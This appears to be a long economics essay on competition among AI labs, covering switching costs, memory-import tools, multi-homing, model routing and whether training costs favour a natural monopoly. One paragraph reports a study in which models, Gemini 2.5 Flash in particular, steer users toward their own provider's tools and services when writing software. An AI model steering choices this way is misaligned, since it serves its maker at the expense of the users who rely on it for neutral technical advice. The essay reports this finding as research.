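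Ordinary network effects can raise both decisiveness and persistence. A company with a tiny early lead can take the whole market, and a rival then has to be much better to win anyone back. Chatbots show little of either effect so far, so they mostly lack one of the main reasons that social networks tipped toward a single winner. How long a lab's market share outlasts its technical lead probably depends more on the data its product has about each customer than on the data pooled from all of them. Any lab can still compete for customers who have not yet chosen a supplier.

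## How hard is it to switch from one AI provider to another?

A lab can keep its customers after a rival overtakes it if they would lose more by leaving than they would gain from the better model. Economists use the term "switching cost" for whatever a customer loses by changing supplier, whether money, time or function. Klemperer's *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (2005) traces these costs to investments that a customer makes in one seller and would have to repeat with the next, such as learning to use software.

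### Low prices first, high prices later

Farrell and Klemperer (2006) set out the simplest model in *Coordination and Lock-In*. Two firms sell the same product for two years, and neither can promise in the first year what it will charge in the second. Suppose serving a customer costs either firm $100 a year, and switching would cost the customer $30 in time and disruption.

In the second year, the firm that already has the customer can charge just under $130, because its rival can't go below $100 without losing money and the customer would spend another $30 on moving. Both firms know in the first year that the winner will make this $30 profit, so they compete for it until the price falls to $70. The customer pays $70 and then $130, a total of $200, which is what two years would have cost if switching were free.

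The total doesn't change, but the customer becomes less likely to leave. Suppose that in the second year the rival's product is worth $20 more to the customer. The first firm can still keep the customer by charging just under $110, so it can hold its market share after losing its technical lead. It loses the customer only if the rival's product is worth over $30 more.

Early market share is therefore worth paying for, but a firm must be able to absorb a $30 loss before it can earn $30. This may partly explain why labs with rich investors offer so much free use.

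Farrell and Klemperer warn that real markets rarely work this neatly. Low opening prices can attract people who leave as soon as the offer ends. Firms may also spend the expected profit on advertising instead of discounts, which doesn't benefit customers. Klemperer adds that in most models switching costs raise firms' profits, because each firm focuses on its own customers and makes little effort to win over its rivals'. He found little convincing evidence for this from real markets, though the few laboratory experiments supported it.

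A firm can also exploit locked-in customers by letting quality slip. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) applies this idea to AI in a theoretical model. A company gains little from monitoring a careless supplier if switching is too expensive, so the supplier has less reason to fix the problem.

Switching costs do not push a market toward a single winner the way network effects can. If firms have to charge old and new customers the same price, a $10 price cut costs a firm with 80 customers $800 and a firm with 20 customers only $200. The larger firm therefore tends to keep its price high, and the smaller one picks up more of the new customers. Klemperer calls this the "fat-cat" effect, and it tends to shrink large market shares and increase small ones.

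### Replacing a model behind an API

A company that only calls a model through an API loses the least by switching. Many providers accept requests in similar formats, and Narayanan and Kapur think software for routing requests to different providers has removed most of the remaining difficulty.

The remaining work of switching is mainly testing. A prompt that gets good answers from Claude may get worse ones from Gemini, so a company that switches has to rerun its tests and rewrite some of its prompts. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) includes prompt libraries and in-house tests among the switching costs that protect American labs. According to *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), the formats of tool calls, the messages a model sends to get a program to do something, also still differ enough between providers that developers have to write adapters.

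Switching providers in the middle of a long conversation costs extra. A provider can store the part of a conversation it has already processed and charge much less for it, but a new provider has to process the whole history. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) tested this by sending the same conversations to a DeepSeek model that had the history stored and to one of Alibaba's Qwen models that didn't. The first message to Qwen cost about 13 times as much as continuing with DeepSeek when the history was 10,000 tokens long, and about 26 times as much when it was 200,000.

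Qwen still charged 44 to 47 percent less than DeepSeek would have charged for the same history if it had not stored a copy. A customer who switches loses the discount once and can then get a similar one from the new provider.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* also offers some evidence from OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can send requests to many models. Between May and September 2025, closed models handled about 80 percent of the tokens there at an average of $1.86 per million. Open models cost $0.23 and performed about 90 percent as well. The paper treats this as a sign of switching costs. But OpenRouter exists to make switching easy, so I expect its customers' choices to reveal more about how much they value the best models than about how hard it is to switch.

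A model can also tie a customer to its maker's other products. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) measured how often models choose tools and services affiliated with their own provider when writing software. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 76 percent of runs, and when it did, about 90 percent of the choices in later files also favored Google's ecosystem. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose affiliated products in 27 percent of runs, and models from Alibaba and IBM did so in under 5 percent. A company could therefore replace Gemini quickly and still have software that depends on Google.

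### Moving a chatbot's memory

People who change chatbots have little to relearn. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* describes moving the saved context as the main difficulty. After a year of conversations, a chatbot may have a record of someone's job, diet and family that a new one lacks.

Labs have begun to make switching easier for their rivals' customers. Anthropic opened an import tool to free users on March 2, 2026. MacRumors' *Anthropic Adds Free Memory Feature and Import Tool to Lure ChatGPT Users* (2026) explains that Anthropic wrote a prompt telling the old chatbot to list its memories of the user in a form Claude can easily read. The user then copies the list into Claude, without needing help from the old provider.

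Google announced similar tools for Gemini later that month in *Make the switch* (2026). Gemini also accepts whole chat histories, which users download from ChatGPT or Claude and upload as a file. The process can take up to a day, according to Google's help page, *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*.

ChatGPT has the most users, so its rivals gain the most from making it easy to leave. But they also want to keep the users they gain. On the day Anthropic opened its import tool to free users, it also gave them Claude's memory feature, which makes Claude harder to leave. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026) reports that the company was trying to hold on to a sudden wave of new users.

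Import tools can't transfer a chatbot's personality. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, users who liked its personality protested under the hashtag #Keep4o until the company brought it back. Narayanan and Kapur present this as a new kind of lock-in, but it doesn't reliably keep users with a lab, because the users were attached to one model and labs replace their models often. OpenAI's own upgrade gave these users a reason to leave.

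Choi and colleagues expect switching costs to grow as personal agents learn people's preferences and habits. This is one of their reasons for assuming that the first firm to release a product keeps more than half of the market after a rival arrives. They don't estimate how much of that share would come from switching costs.

### How agents tie a business to its supplier

Agents inside a company can build up much more than a chatbot's memory. Suppose an insurer first uses a model to sort its letters and later has an agent settle simple claims. Over a year, the agent accumulates notes on past cases and on how the company handles unusual ones. The IT department reviews its security and gives it permission to read customer records and make payments. Staff write reusable instructions, called skills, for particular jobs the agent does. They learn to check its work, and some get out of practice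 at settling claims themselves.

If the insurer switches to a better agent, it can easily copy the skills, since they are mostly text. But it has to repeat the security review, set up the permissions again and retrain its staff, and it may be unable to export the old agent's notes.

Prepaid contracts also make switching more expensive. Suppose the insurer has paid $1 million in advance and used $600,000 of it. The next $400,000 of work costs nothing more with the old supplier, so a rival's agent has to be good enough to justify paying again for that work. This obstacle disappears when the credits run out, whereas the agent's notes keep growing.

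Narayanan and Kapur think that labs will build such ties deliberately. Raw inference, which means running a model and selling its output by the token, is easy to replace, so they expect competition to push the price of tokens down toward the cost of producing them. A lab could avoid this by gaining something close to a monopoly, but they consider that unlikely because at least three labs have stayed at the frontier. The other option is to sell products that customers can't replace so easily.

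Chatbots and coding agents are already a step in this direction. ChatGPT has long brought in most of OpenAI's revenue. Labs also sell services that draw on a company's own documents, and they work with consulting firms to redesign jobs around AI.

The most ambitious version is an agent that companies treat as a digital worker. Narayanan and Kapur see Claude Tag as perhaps the first such product from a major lab. An agent that works with every team would learn things about the company that nobody has written down. Unless its maker lets customers take that knowledge elsewhere, they argue, the agent becomes like an employee that the company can't fire. Labs could then compete for what companies spend on wages, which is far more than they spend on software. For the same reasons, Narayanan and Kapur expect companies to resist this product more than any other.

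They also think switching can be slow even when it costs almost nothing. In work such as writing or giving advice, a buyer may be unable to tell which model did better, even after seeing the results. Such buyers tend to rely on reputation, as they do when choosing a lawyer.

Much of this is a forecast, because Claude Tag was about a month old when Narayanan and Kapur published their essay, and their evidence for lock-in comes largely from older business software. OpenAI and Anthropic are also at a disadvantage, since a company's records are usually stored in systems run by firms such as Salesforce and SAP. Microsoft and Google can add AI to office software that companies already buy. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) concludes that the two have indirect lock-in through these products, while the specialist AI companies have very little.

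### How often businesses switch

Menlo Ventures (2025), an investor in Anthropic, surveyed 150 technical decision-makers at start-ups and large companies between June 30 and July 10, 2025. Over the previous year, 11 percent had switched AI vendors, 66 percent had moved to a newer model from the same vendor and 23 percent had not changed models.

Yet OpenAI's share of business use fell from 50 percent at the end of 2023 to 25 percent by the middle of 2025. Rapid growth helps explain how this could happen even if few customers switched. Menlo estimated that spending on model APIs rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in about six months. Even if every customer had kept its existing spending with the same provider, that spending would have made up only 42 percent of the new total. A firm with half of the existing spending and a tenth of the added spending would have ended up with about 27 percent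 of the market without losing a single customer. Switching costs therefore protect a leader's share much less while most spending is new.

Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, can see what its customers pay for. According to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*, OpenAI and Anthropic were each losing about 4 percent of their business customers a month in January 2026. At that rate, a lab would keep about 61 percent of its customers for a year. Anthropic was growing mainly because OpenAI's customers were adding it as a second supplier.

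By May, Ramp reported that 43 percent of Anthropic's customers had switched from another vendor. OpenAI's share of businesses had fallen by more than four percentage points since December, so some companies may have begun to replace it. But about half of the businesses paying OpenAI or Anthropic still paid both, and some of the customers counted as switching may have kept their old vendor.

Zapier's *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core* found that 89 percent of the American executives it surveyed thought they could change AI vendors within four weeks. Two thirds had already tried to move between AI platforms, but 58 percent of those had failed or found it much harder than they expected. The survey covered 542 executives, according to eCommerceNews' *Zapier survey warns of AI vendor lock-in in enterprises* (2026).

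In IBM's *The Calculus of AI Sovereignty*, 71 percent of 1,000 executives said that switching their main AI vendor or model would be difficult. According to IDM's *AI Vendor Lock-In Now a Business Continuity Risk*, the survey ran from February through April 2026 and covered 16 countries. Both companies sell products that promise to reduce dependence on a single AI vendor, so they have a reason to stress the problem. A difficult switch can still be finished within a month, and executives who had tried switching could judge the difficulty better than those who were guessing.

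### Can buyers keep their options open?

Businesses have been locked in to other software before, and many are trying to avoid it with AI. In Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026), several business leaders said their IT teams were avoiding long commitments to any one model so that they could change providers. In Zapier's survey, 34 percent of companies said they designed their systems around portable data and standard APIs, and 29 percent negotiated shorter or more flexible contracts. Some companies may have done both, so between 37 and 66 percent did neither.

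Narayanan and Kapur accept that buyers could defeat much of the labs' strategy. Experienced purchasing departments will ask for portability before they sign, and antitrust authorities can easily spot contracts that trap customers. If open standards keep the software that coordinates agents simple and replaceable, profits may go to the companies that use agents and the firms that install them.

The Model Context Protocol, the shared standard for connecting models to other programs, lets a company keep its connectors when it changes labs. But *Token Economics for LLM Agents* points out that each lab's product still handles model choice and logins differently, and that stored memory and document collections are expensive to move. Switching could therefore become harder even as tokens get cheaper.

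The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation often lets people obtain a machine-readable copy of the personal data they have given a company and take it to another. That should cover a user's messages to a chatbot, but European regulators' guidance excludes what the company has inferred from those messages, which may be much of what a chatbot's memory contains. Anthropic's import prompt can therefore retrieve information that the law may not oblige OpenAI to hand over.

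This right belongs to individuals, so an insurer can't use it to recover an agent's notes on how the company settles claims. The EU's Data Act has separate rules for customers who leave cloud services, but otherwise businesses rely largely on the terms they negotiate. Narayanan and Kapur want governments to set portability requirements before customers become dependent. They think American and British competition authorities are looking mostly at chips, data centers and models, where switching is easiest to see and agents' accumulated knowledge matters little.

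## How many AI models do customers use at once?

Switching costs matter less if a customer can add a second supplier without leaving the first. Economists call using several competing suppliers at once multi-homing. A company that pays both OpenAI and Anthropic multi-homes, and so does a person who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini.

Suppose an insurer uses AI to write software and to sort letters. Lab A's model is worth $50,000 a year more than lab B's for the software, but B's is worth $20,000 a year more for the letters. If the insurer has to choose one lab, it chooses A, and B earns nothing even though its model is better at sorting letters. If the insurer can use both, it uses B for the letters, and B earns some income to spend on improving its model.

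Multi-homing also weakens the forces that tip a market. Someone who keeps two messaging apps can reach the users of both, so the larger network is no reason to delete the smaller app. Similarly, a customer who uses models from two labs can supply data to both.

However, each additional lab brings another security review, data agreement, billing arrangement and set of usage reports, as Costa (2026) points out in *The Multi-Lab Enterprise*. If these cost the insurer $30,000 a year, they outweigh B's $20,000 advantage, and A gets both jobs. OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, removes much of this cost by offering hundreds of models through one account and one interface. It also publishes how many tokens each model handles, so economists have used its data to study how customers choose.

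### What customers do when a new model comes out

Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, collected OpenRouter's daily figures from January 11 to April 11, 2025, and examined three model releases. After each one, use of the new model jumped and then settled within a few weeks.

The new models differed in where their use came from. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell sharply, but use of rival models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek's showed no obvious change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap but not among the most capable models, soon handled more tokens than any of the models Fradkin compared it with, yet use of those models did not visibly fall. Use of Gemini 2.5 Pro also grew without an obvious drop in use of its rivals, although Google at first limited how much developers could use it.

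Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained more popular than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though it cost $3 per million input tokens to Gemini's $1.25 and scored 60.4 percent on a programming test without its reasoning mode, compared with Gemini's 72.9 percent. Fradkin concludes that customers have different tastes in models, so a lab can keep selling without having the best one.

This method can miss customers who leave a rival. Use of OpenRouter grew from about 50 billion to over 250 billion tokens a day during the study, so a rival could lose some customers to Gemini and still show no decline. A large app joining OpenRouter in the week of a release could also look like the effect of that release.

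Fradkin also examined four apps that get their models through OpenRouter. In the programming tools Cline and Roo Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most popular, with Gemini 2.5 Pro a strong second. Two chat apps, SillyTavern and Shapes Inc, used quite different mixtures. But a mixture within an app doesn't show that any one person uses several models. If 60 programmers use only Claude and 40 use only Gemini, the app's total looks the same as if all 100 split their work 60/40 between the two.

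### Leading one task without leading the market

A longer study, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), found that three labs led OpenRouter at different times in 2025. Anthropic's share peaked at 50 percent early in the year, Google's rose to just above 40 percent by midyear, and xAI gained a large share from late August. Individual models lost their places even faster. The ten most popular models in December, none of which existed in February, handled about 60 percent of tokens, compared with about 30 percent in September.

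OpenRouter's market was much more concentrated within most individual tasks than overall. On the index competition authorities use to measure concentration, translation scored nearly 8,000, about the same as a market split 88 to 12 between two firms. Programming, health and marketing scored between 3,000 and 5,000. So a lab could dominate one kind of work and have little of another, as B does with the insurer's letters.

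*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) uses OpenRouter's own records of more than 100 trillion tokens. The team came from OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They could see which model handled each request and when, but not the text. To identify subjects, they relied on software that sorted about 0.25 percent of requests. In these records, Anthropic received more than 60 percent of the money spent on programming for most of the period studied. Open-weight models handled about a third of all tokens by late 2025, and more than half of that work was role-play, such as interactive stories.

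They also grouped users by the month they first tried a model and counted how many came back. Among people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, about 40 percent were still using it five months later. People who started later tended to leave sooner.

Aubakirova and colleagues call this the "Glass Slipper" effect. Developers keep using the first model that can do a difficult job because they have built their software around it. This explanation is plausible, but the earliest users may also have been the keenest. Even in these unusually loyal groups, about 60 percent of users stopped using the model within five months, though some may have moved to a newer model from the same lab.

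Some customers may divide their work between closed and open models. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student thesis at New York University, estimates that when one product's price rises 10 percent, use of a typical product of the same type, open or closed, grows by about 1.3 percent. Use of a typical product of the other type grows by less than 0.1 percent. This could mean that customers use the two types for different jobs, or that the two types have different customers.

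### Are OpenRouter's customers typical?

People who go to a marketplace built for choosing among models are more likely than others to use several. Benzell and Fradkin discussed this problem in *One LLM to rule them all?*, a podcast episode recorded in May 2025. Fradkin agreed that the data are weak evidence about ordinary consumers, who tend to stay with whatever they already use. But he thought the programming apps were fairly typical of their field, because Cline and Roo Code offer much the same features as better-known tools such as Cursor.

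Demirer and colleagues also checked a different group of customers, using records from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, from July 2023 to June 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Microsoft. Azure's customers probably include more large, established companies, and the records list which models each company used. The share of companies using only one model in a given month fell from over 75 percent to just over 50 percent.

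However, most of the companies that used several models in June 2025 gave more than 90 percent of their work to one of them. Fewer than a quarter of all the companies therefore gave a tenth or more of their work to models other than their main one. Demirer and colleagues think most companies that used several models were experimenting with the others rather than relying on different models for different tasks.

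The Azure data show that the use of several models extends well beyond OpenRouter but is often shallow. They are much less useful for measuring how many companies buy from rival labs. OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones on Azure at the time, so a company using two of them counted as using several models even though OpenAI got all of its business. This makes competition between labs look stronger than it is. A company that used GPT-4o on Azure and Claude through Amazon counted as using one model, which makes competition look weaker than it is.

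### Businesses add labs more often than they replace them

Surveys find that large companies much more often use models from several labs at once. For *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) surveyed 100 senior executives for a16z, an investor in OpenAI. Eighty-one percent of the executives' companies used at least three model families in testing or production, up from 68 percent less than a year earlier.

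Anthropic's models were in production at 44 percent of the companies, and in production or testing at over 63 percent. The executives were also not a random sample, and Wang and colleagues warn that the sample may overrepresent companies that are ahead in adopting AI.

In Ramp's payment records, about half of the businesses paying OpenAI or Anthropic paid both. These records are better evidence because a company is less likely to keep paying for something it has only tried once, but they don't show how each business divided its work between the two.

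Customers seem to buy from several labs mainly because the labs are good at different things. In the 2026 survey, OpenAI led in general chatbots and customer support, while Anthropic led in software development and data analysis. An earlier survey by a16z (2025) found that avoiding lock-in mattered less than differences between models.

According to Costa, the legal software company Harvey built its product entirely on OpenAI's models, but in 2025 its own tests found that seven models, including three from other labs, beat its original system. Gemini was best at drafting and OpenAI's o3 at pre-trial analysis. Harvey now uses models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

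The bank JPMorgan built an internal AI system for more than 200,000 employees that can use models from different suppliers, because it did not want to depend on one. Morgan Stanley instead chose a close partnership with OpenAI. The United States government signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google within fifteen days in August 2025, paying each no more than $1 per agency. The labs presumably accepted such a low price to secure a place among the government's suppliers.

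Costa expects large companies to keep using several labs, since the labs' models are becoming more specialized. This is uncertain, because a lab that became best at most tasks would remove the main reason for having a second supplier, and Microsoft and Google can make one supplier more convenient by including AI in their office software. The Azure data also suggest that a company can have many models and still depend on one.

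### Most people use one chatbot

Consumers are much less likely to use several. In the second quarter of 2026, 86 percent of Americans who used chatbot apps used only one, 11 percent used two and 3 percent used three or more, according to Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026). The company, which tracks mobile apps, counted an app only if the person opened it at least five times in a month.

A looser definition gives a higher figure. In February, Nolan (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* that one in five AI users had several apps, also based on Apptopia's data. Apptopia has since said that this count included apps people had opened only once. Neither figure appears to include websites, so someone who uses ChatGPT on their phone and Claude in their browser at work may be counted as using only one.

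*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) found almost the reverse. Of 170 active users who gave complete answers, 82 percent had used at least two chatbots and 53 percent at least three. But the survey asked about the previous six months, and it recruited mainly through Reddit and other online technology communities, so Apptopia's figure is a better guide to the general public.

Enthusiasts sometimes use a second chatbot for reasons other than quality. Some people interviewed for *One Is Not Enough* (2026) used one model for ideas, another for a draft and a third for polishing. Others checked one model's answers with another. One participant asked Gemini to find evidence for an answer from ChatGPT, then asked ChatGPT whether the evidence was correct. A lab with a slightly worse model can still be used for this kind of checking, because the user wants a second opinion.

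People who try a second chatbot usually don't use their first one less. Apptopia compared the 30 days before and after people downloaded a second app. ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5 percent less time in ChatGPT afterward, but Claude users who downloaded ChatGPT and Grok users who downloaded either one spent more time in their original app. They may have downloaded the second app when they needed AI more, so the increases don't show that trying a rival makes people more loyal.

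### How model routing works

A person has to decide which chatbot to open, but software can make that decision for every request. Model routing means sending each request automatically to one of several models according to cost, quality or availability. A typical system works in four steps:

1. It estimates how difficult the request is. A small model or a simple rule might recognize that a change of address is easy and a disputed insurance claim is hard.
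2. It picks a model, usually the cheapest one likely to do the job well enough.
3. It checks the answer. Software can run a program's tests or confirm that a form is complete, or a second model can grade the text.
4. It falls back on a stronger model if the answer fails, or on another supplier if the first is unavailable.

Some systems use only part of this process. *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes choosing a model before sending the request from comparing several models' answers afterward. The first method is cheaper because only one model runs, but a wrong guess can go unnoticed. Most of the paper's authors work at Martian, a company that sells routing.

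Suppose the insurer receives a million letters a year, and its best model costs 10 cents per letter. Using that model for every letter costs $100,000. If the insurer instead sends 70 percent of the letters to a model that costs 1 cent per letter, it pays $7,000 for those and $30,000 for the rest. The total is $37,000, which is 63 percent less.

Mistakes reduce the savings. If one in ten of the cheap model's answers fails the check and goes to the expensive model, the insurer pays another $7,000, and the savings fall to 56 percent. If the check also costs 1 cent per letter, they fall to 49 percent. Errors that the check misses can be much worse. If the cheap model makes such errors in an extra 1 percent of its letters, and each costs $10 to fix later, the insurer loses $70,000 and would have been better off using the expensive model for everything.

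Models' prices and customers' needs vary enough to make it attractive to route each task to a suitable model. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90 percent less than closed models with similar scores, and that people used far less capable models for translation than for programming. Costa cites FrugalGPT, a system that matched the best model's quality in tests while cutting costs by up to 98 percent. Another system, RouteLLM, saved 85 percent on one test and 45 percent on another, so the savings depend heavily on the task.

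### Routing between rivals and within one lab

Routing doesn't always create competition between labs. If lab A makes both of the insurer's models, it receives the whole $37,000. If lab B makes the cheap one, B handles 70 percent of the letters and receives $7,000, which is 19 percent of the total, and A receives the other $30,000.

Labs therefore have a reason to offer cheap models of their own. Google sells Gemini Flash for quick, inexpensive work and Gemini Pro for harder tasks. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began choosing between a fast model and one that reasons for longer. Customers can use several models this way without buying from a second lab.

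Much of the switching between models on OpenRouter is also within one lab, as when Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenRouter can send a request for one model to any of several companies that run it. This protects customers from outages and high prices, but they are still using the same lab's model.

Who controls the router therefore matters, because a router belonging to the customer or an independent company can choose any lab's model, while a lab has little reason to let its own router recommend a rival's. Quirke and colleagues argue that chatbots designed to do everything keep people from discovering specialized models that would do some jobs better. They sell routing, so they have a commercial interest in this argument, but Apptopia's figures are consistent with it, since people who open only one app are unlikely to try a specialized model.

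### What routing does to a technical lead

A router can move work to a better model as soon as tests show it is better, and away again just as quickly. Routing between labs therefore tends to increase decisiveness and reduce persistence.

Suppose a market is worth 100 a year, and A's model is 1.5 times as good as B's for one year before B catches up. If, without routers, the decisiveness d is 2 and 90% of any advantage survives each year, A takes 69 instead of 50 in the first year and earns about 192 extra over time. If routers raise d to 10 and no advantage survives, A takes 98 in the first year, but its extra income is only 48, a quarter as much, all of it earned in that year.

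Routers that also consider price would limit A's gain in the first year. If a cheap model can handle 70 percent of requests, A won't win those requests by being the best at difficult work. Several labs can also lead at the same time if they are best at different tasks.

Models have both gained and lost share quickly on OpenRouter. Grok Code Fast 1 won a very large share within a week of its release in August 2025, helped by low prices and free access in Roo Code. Gemini 2.0 Flash was one of the most used models early in 2025 but had a negligible share by December. Many of these changes came from people choosing a new model themselves, which suggests that fully automatic routing could make leads even shorter.

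Routing works best for requests that stand alone, such as sorting a letter. Long conversations, and agents that have built up notes and permissions, are harder to move to another model. A better rival would therefore take longer to win that work, but could also keep it longer.

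## Can several labs survive rising training costs and falling prices?

Customers who use several models leave room for more than one lab. But each lab has to earn enough to train its next model, and training keeps getting more expensive while the price of tokens falls.

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more firms could. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, the condition is

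C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

for every way of dividing the output between two firms. Suppose training a model costs $1 billion, generating a million tokens costs $2, and customers want 500 trillion tokens a year. One lab could supply them all for $2 billion, or $4 per million tokens. Two labs with half the customers each would spend $3 billion between them, or $6 per million, because they would both pay for training.

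The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman think AI has this cost structure. As Goldstein and Salib summarize their case, a model is expensive to train and cheap to run, so the average cost per request falls with each additional request, and the high training cost keeps newcomers out.

Korinek and Vipra add that one model can edit text, plan holidays and find errors in software, so a lab can spread its training costs over many industries. They estimate that the computing to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023, and report that spending on the largest models had roughly tripled every year. At that pace, a leading model would cost about $3.8 billion to train in 2026.

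### Is following the leaders cheap?

If training cost is fixed and each token costs the same to serve, one lab can always supply the market more cheaply than several, but its advantage shrinks as the market grows. Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and serving all customers costs $20 billion. One lab can supply them for $21 billion and two labs for $22 billion. The second lab adds only 5 percent to the total, which customers might be willing to pay for a choice of suppliers.

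Goldstein and Salib think AI is already in roughly this position. They compare a speculative estimate of $1 billion for training GPT-5 with perhaps $5 billion for running ChatGPT and more than $13 billion of revenue for OpenAI in 2025. They also point out that having a single supplier may not be the cheapest arrangement if its costs rise when its factory is full.

Goldstein and Salib also argue that a lab can follow about six months behind the leaders for a fraction of the cost. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4. In late 2024, DeepSeek trained V3, a much better model, for just over $5 million, although that figure excludes the research that made it possible. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. Goldstein and Salib write that railroads would not have been much of a natural monopoly if the cost of laying track had fallen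 that fast.

If the cost of matching a model halves every eight months, it falls only about 40 percent in six months, so a copy of a $1 billion model would still cost about $590 million. Much of the saving has to come from accepting a slightly worse model. Performance rises so slowly with computing power that doubling it takes several factors of ten more computing. If doubling performance takes 1,000 times as much, a lab with a tenth of the leader's computing power can reach about 79 percent of the leader's performance.

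This is a good explanation of why so many developers stay close to the frontier, but it is less convincing about the cost of being there, because one training run is a small part of what a leading lab spends. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports figures from OpenAI's audited 2025 accounts, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power.

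Goldstein and Salib attribute such losses mainly to investment in research and growth. But if a lab has to invest in new research every year to keep its customers, that spending is a regular cost of staying in business.

### When competition removes the profit

Followers also limit what the leaders can charge. The nineteenth-century French mathematician Joseph Bertrand considered firms that sell identical products and compete only on price. Suppose labs A and B have equally good models that cost $2 per million tokens to run, and both charge $5. If A cuts its price to $4.90, it wins every customer. B then offers $4.80, and the cuts continue until both charge $2.

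This is Bertrand competition, which pushes the price down to marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. Economists call the result a paradox because two firms are enough to remove all the profit. At $2, neither lab earns anything toward its $1 billion training cost. One may eventually give up, and the survivor can then raise its price. Fierce price competition can therefore lead to a monopoly when fixed costs are high.

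Narayanan and Kapur think selling a model's output by the token comes unusually close to Bertrand's conditions. At least three labs make models of similar quality, and buyers can see this from hundreds of public tests. The labs spend similar amounts on training and running them. Any lab can serve nearly the whole market, whereas a railroad often had a region to itself. Labs can change their prices freely, and cheaper models would undercut them if they tried to collude. Customers who only use an API can also switch labs easily.

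Higher volume would not easily make up for thin margins. Narayanan and Kapur cite estimates that firms will invest $4 trillion to $8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. To recover that over five years at a net margin of 5 percent, which is more than airlines usually earn, the firms would need revenue of $16 trillion to $32 trillion a year. The upper figure is about a quarter of the world economy.

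Narayanan and Kapur don't expect the full squeeze until progress slows. For now, each expensive training run still produces a better model, so labs reinvest all their revenue and more to keep up.

The weakest part of this argument is its assumption that customers see the models as interchangeable. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found that closed models received more than 95 percent of the money spent through OpenRouter, although they cost about six times as much as open ones. Many customers chose a closed model even when an open one was cheaper and scored higher on tests.

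Nagle and Yue estimate that moving those customers to the better open models would cut average prices by over 70 percent. They can't tell whether the customers stay because of switching costs, trust in a brand, concerns about foreign models or qualities the tests miss. OpenRouter also handles under 1 percent of the market. Still, a market where so many buyers pay six times as much is far from the one Bertrand described.

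Price differences can persist even when companies sell the same product. Any company with enough chips can run an open model and sell its output, and more than twenty companies offer some of the popular open models. Demirer and colleagues found that these companies often charged very different prices for the same model. Faster service explained some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

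### Why a bigger market may not hold more leading labs

A lab chooses how much to spend on training, and it can spend more to attract customers from its rivals. The economist John Sutton examined this kind of competition in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). A sunk cost is money that a firm can't recover if it leaves the market. Sutton called a sunk cost exogenous if technology determines it, as it might for a factory, and endogenous if firms choose it, as they do with advertising and research.

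Suppose every lab has to spend a fixed $1 billion a year on training, and the labs together earn $10 billion a year after the cost of running their models. If they share that income equally, the market can support ten labs. If the income grows to $100 billion, the market can support a hundred.

Sutton found that a growing market doesn't split among many small firms when firms compete by spending more on quality. A better product earns more in a larger market, so the leading firms spend more as the market grows, which makes competing with them more expensive. In the twenty food and drink industries he studied across six countries, larger markets could have many small firms if firms advertised little, but a few firms kept a large share of even the largest markets when advertising was heavy.

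A simple contest shows how the size of the market can drop out of the calculation. Let S be the total income left after running costs, and suppose the labs divide it in proportion to their spending raised to a power e. If there are n equal labs, each keeps increasing its spending until it reaches

S × e × (n − 1) / n²

and it can cover that spending from its share, S / n, only if

n ≤ e / (e − 1)

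when e is greater than 1. If e is 1.5, the market can support three leading labs. With $10 billion to divide, each spends $3.33 billion and breaks even. With $100 billion, each spends $33.3 billion, and there is still room for only three. A fourth lab that spent $1 billion in the smaller market would earn only about $520 million.

Competition of this kind tends to make a market winner-take-most. If e is 1.5, a lab that spends half as much as a rival gets only 35 percent as much income, which leaves it with less to spend on its next model. But a large market can support more than one expensive model, and smaller developers can sell cheap models to customers who don't need the best. A few large labs will probably earn most of the income, and many small developers will share the rest. Sutton's theory gives a minimum level of concentration, so it doesn't rule out a single dominant firm.

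The number of leading labs has no limit if e is 1 or less, which may be true of AI. If doubling a model's performance takes 1,000 times the spending, performance rises with spending to the power of about 0.1. A lab's share rises with performance to the power d, the decisiveness, so e is about d/10. The number of leading labs would therefore be limited only if customers were very sensitive to quality, with d above 10. They might be that sensitive when choosing agents for long jobs, but probably not for other work.

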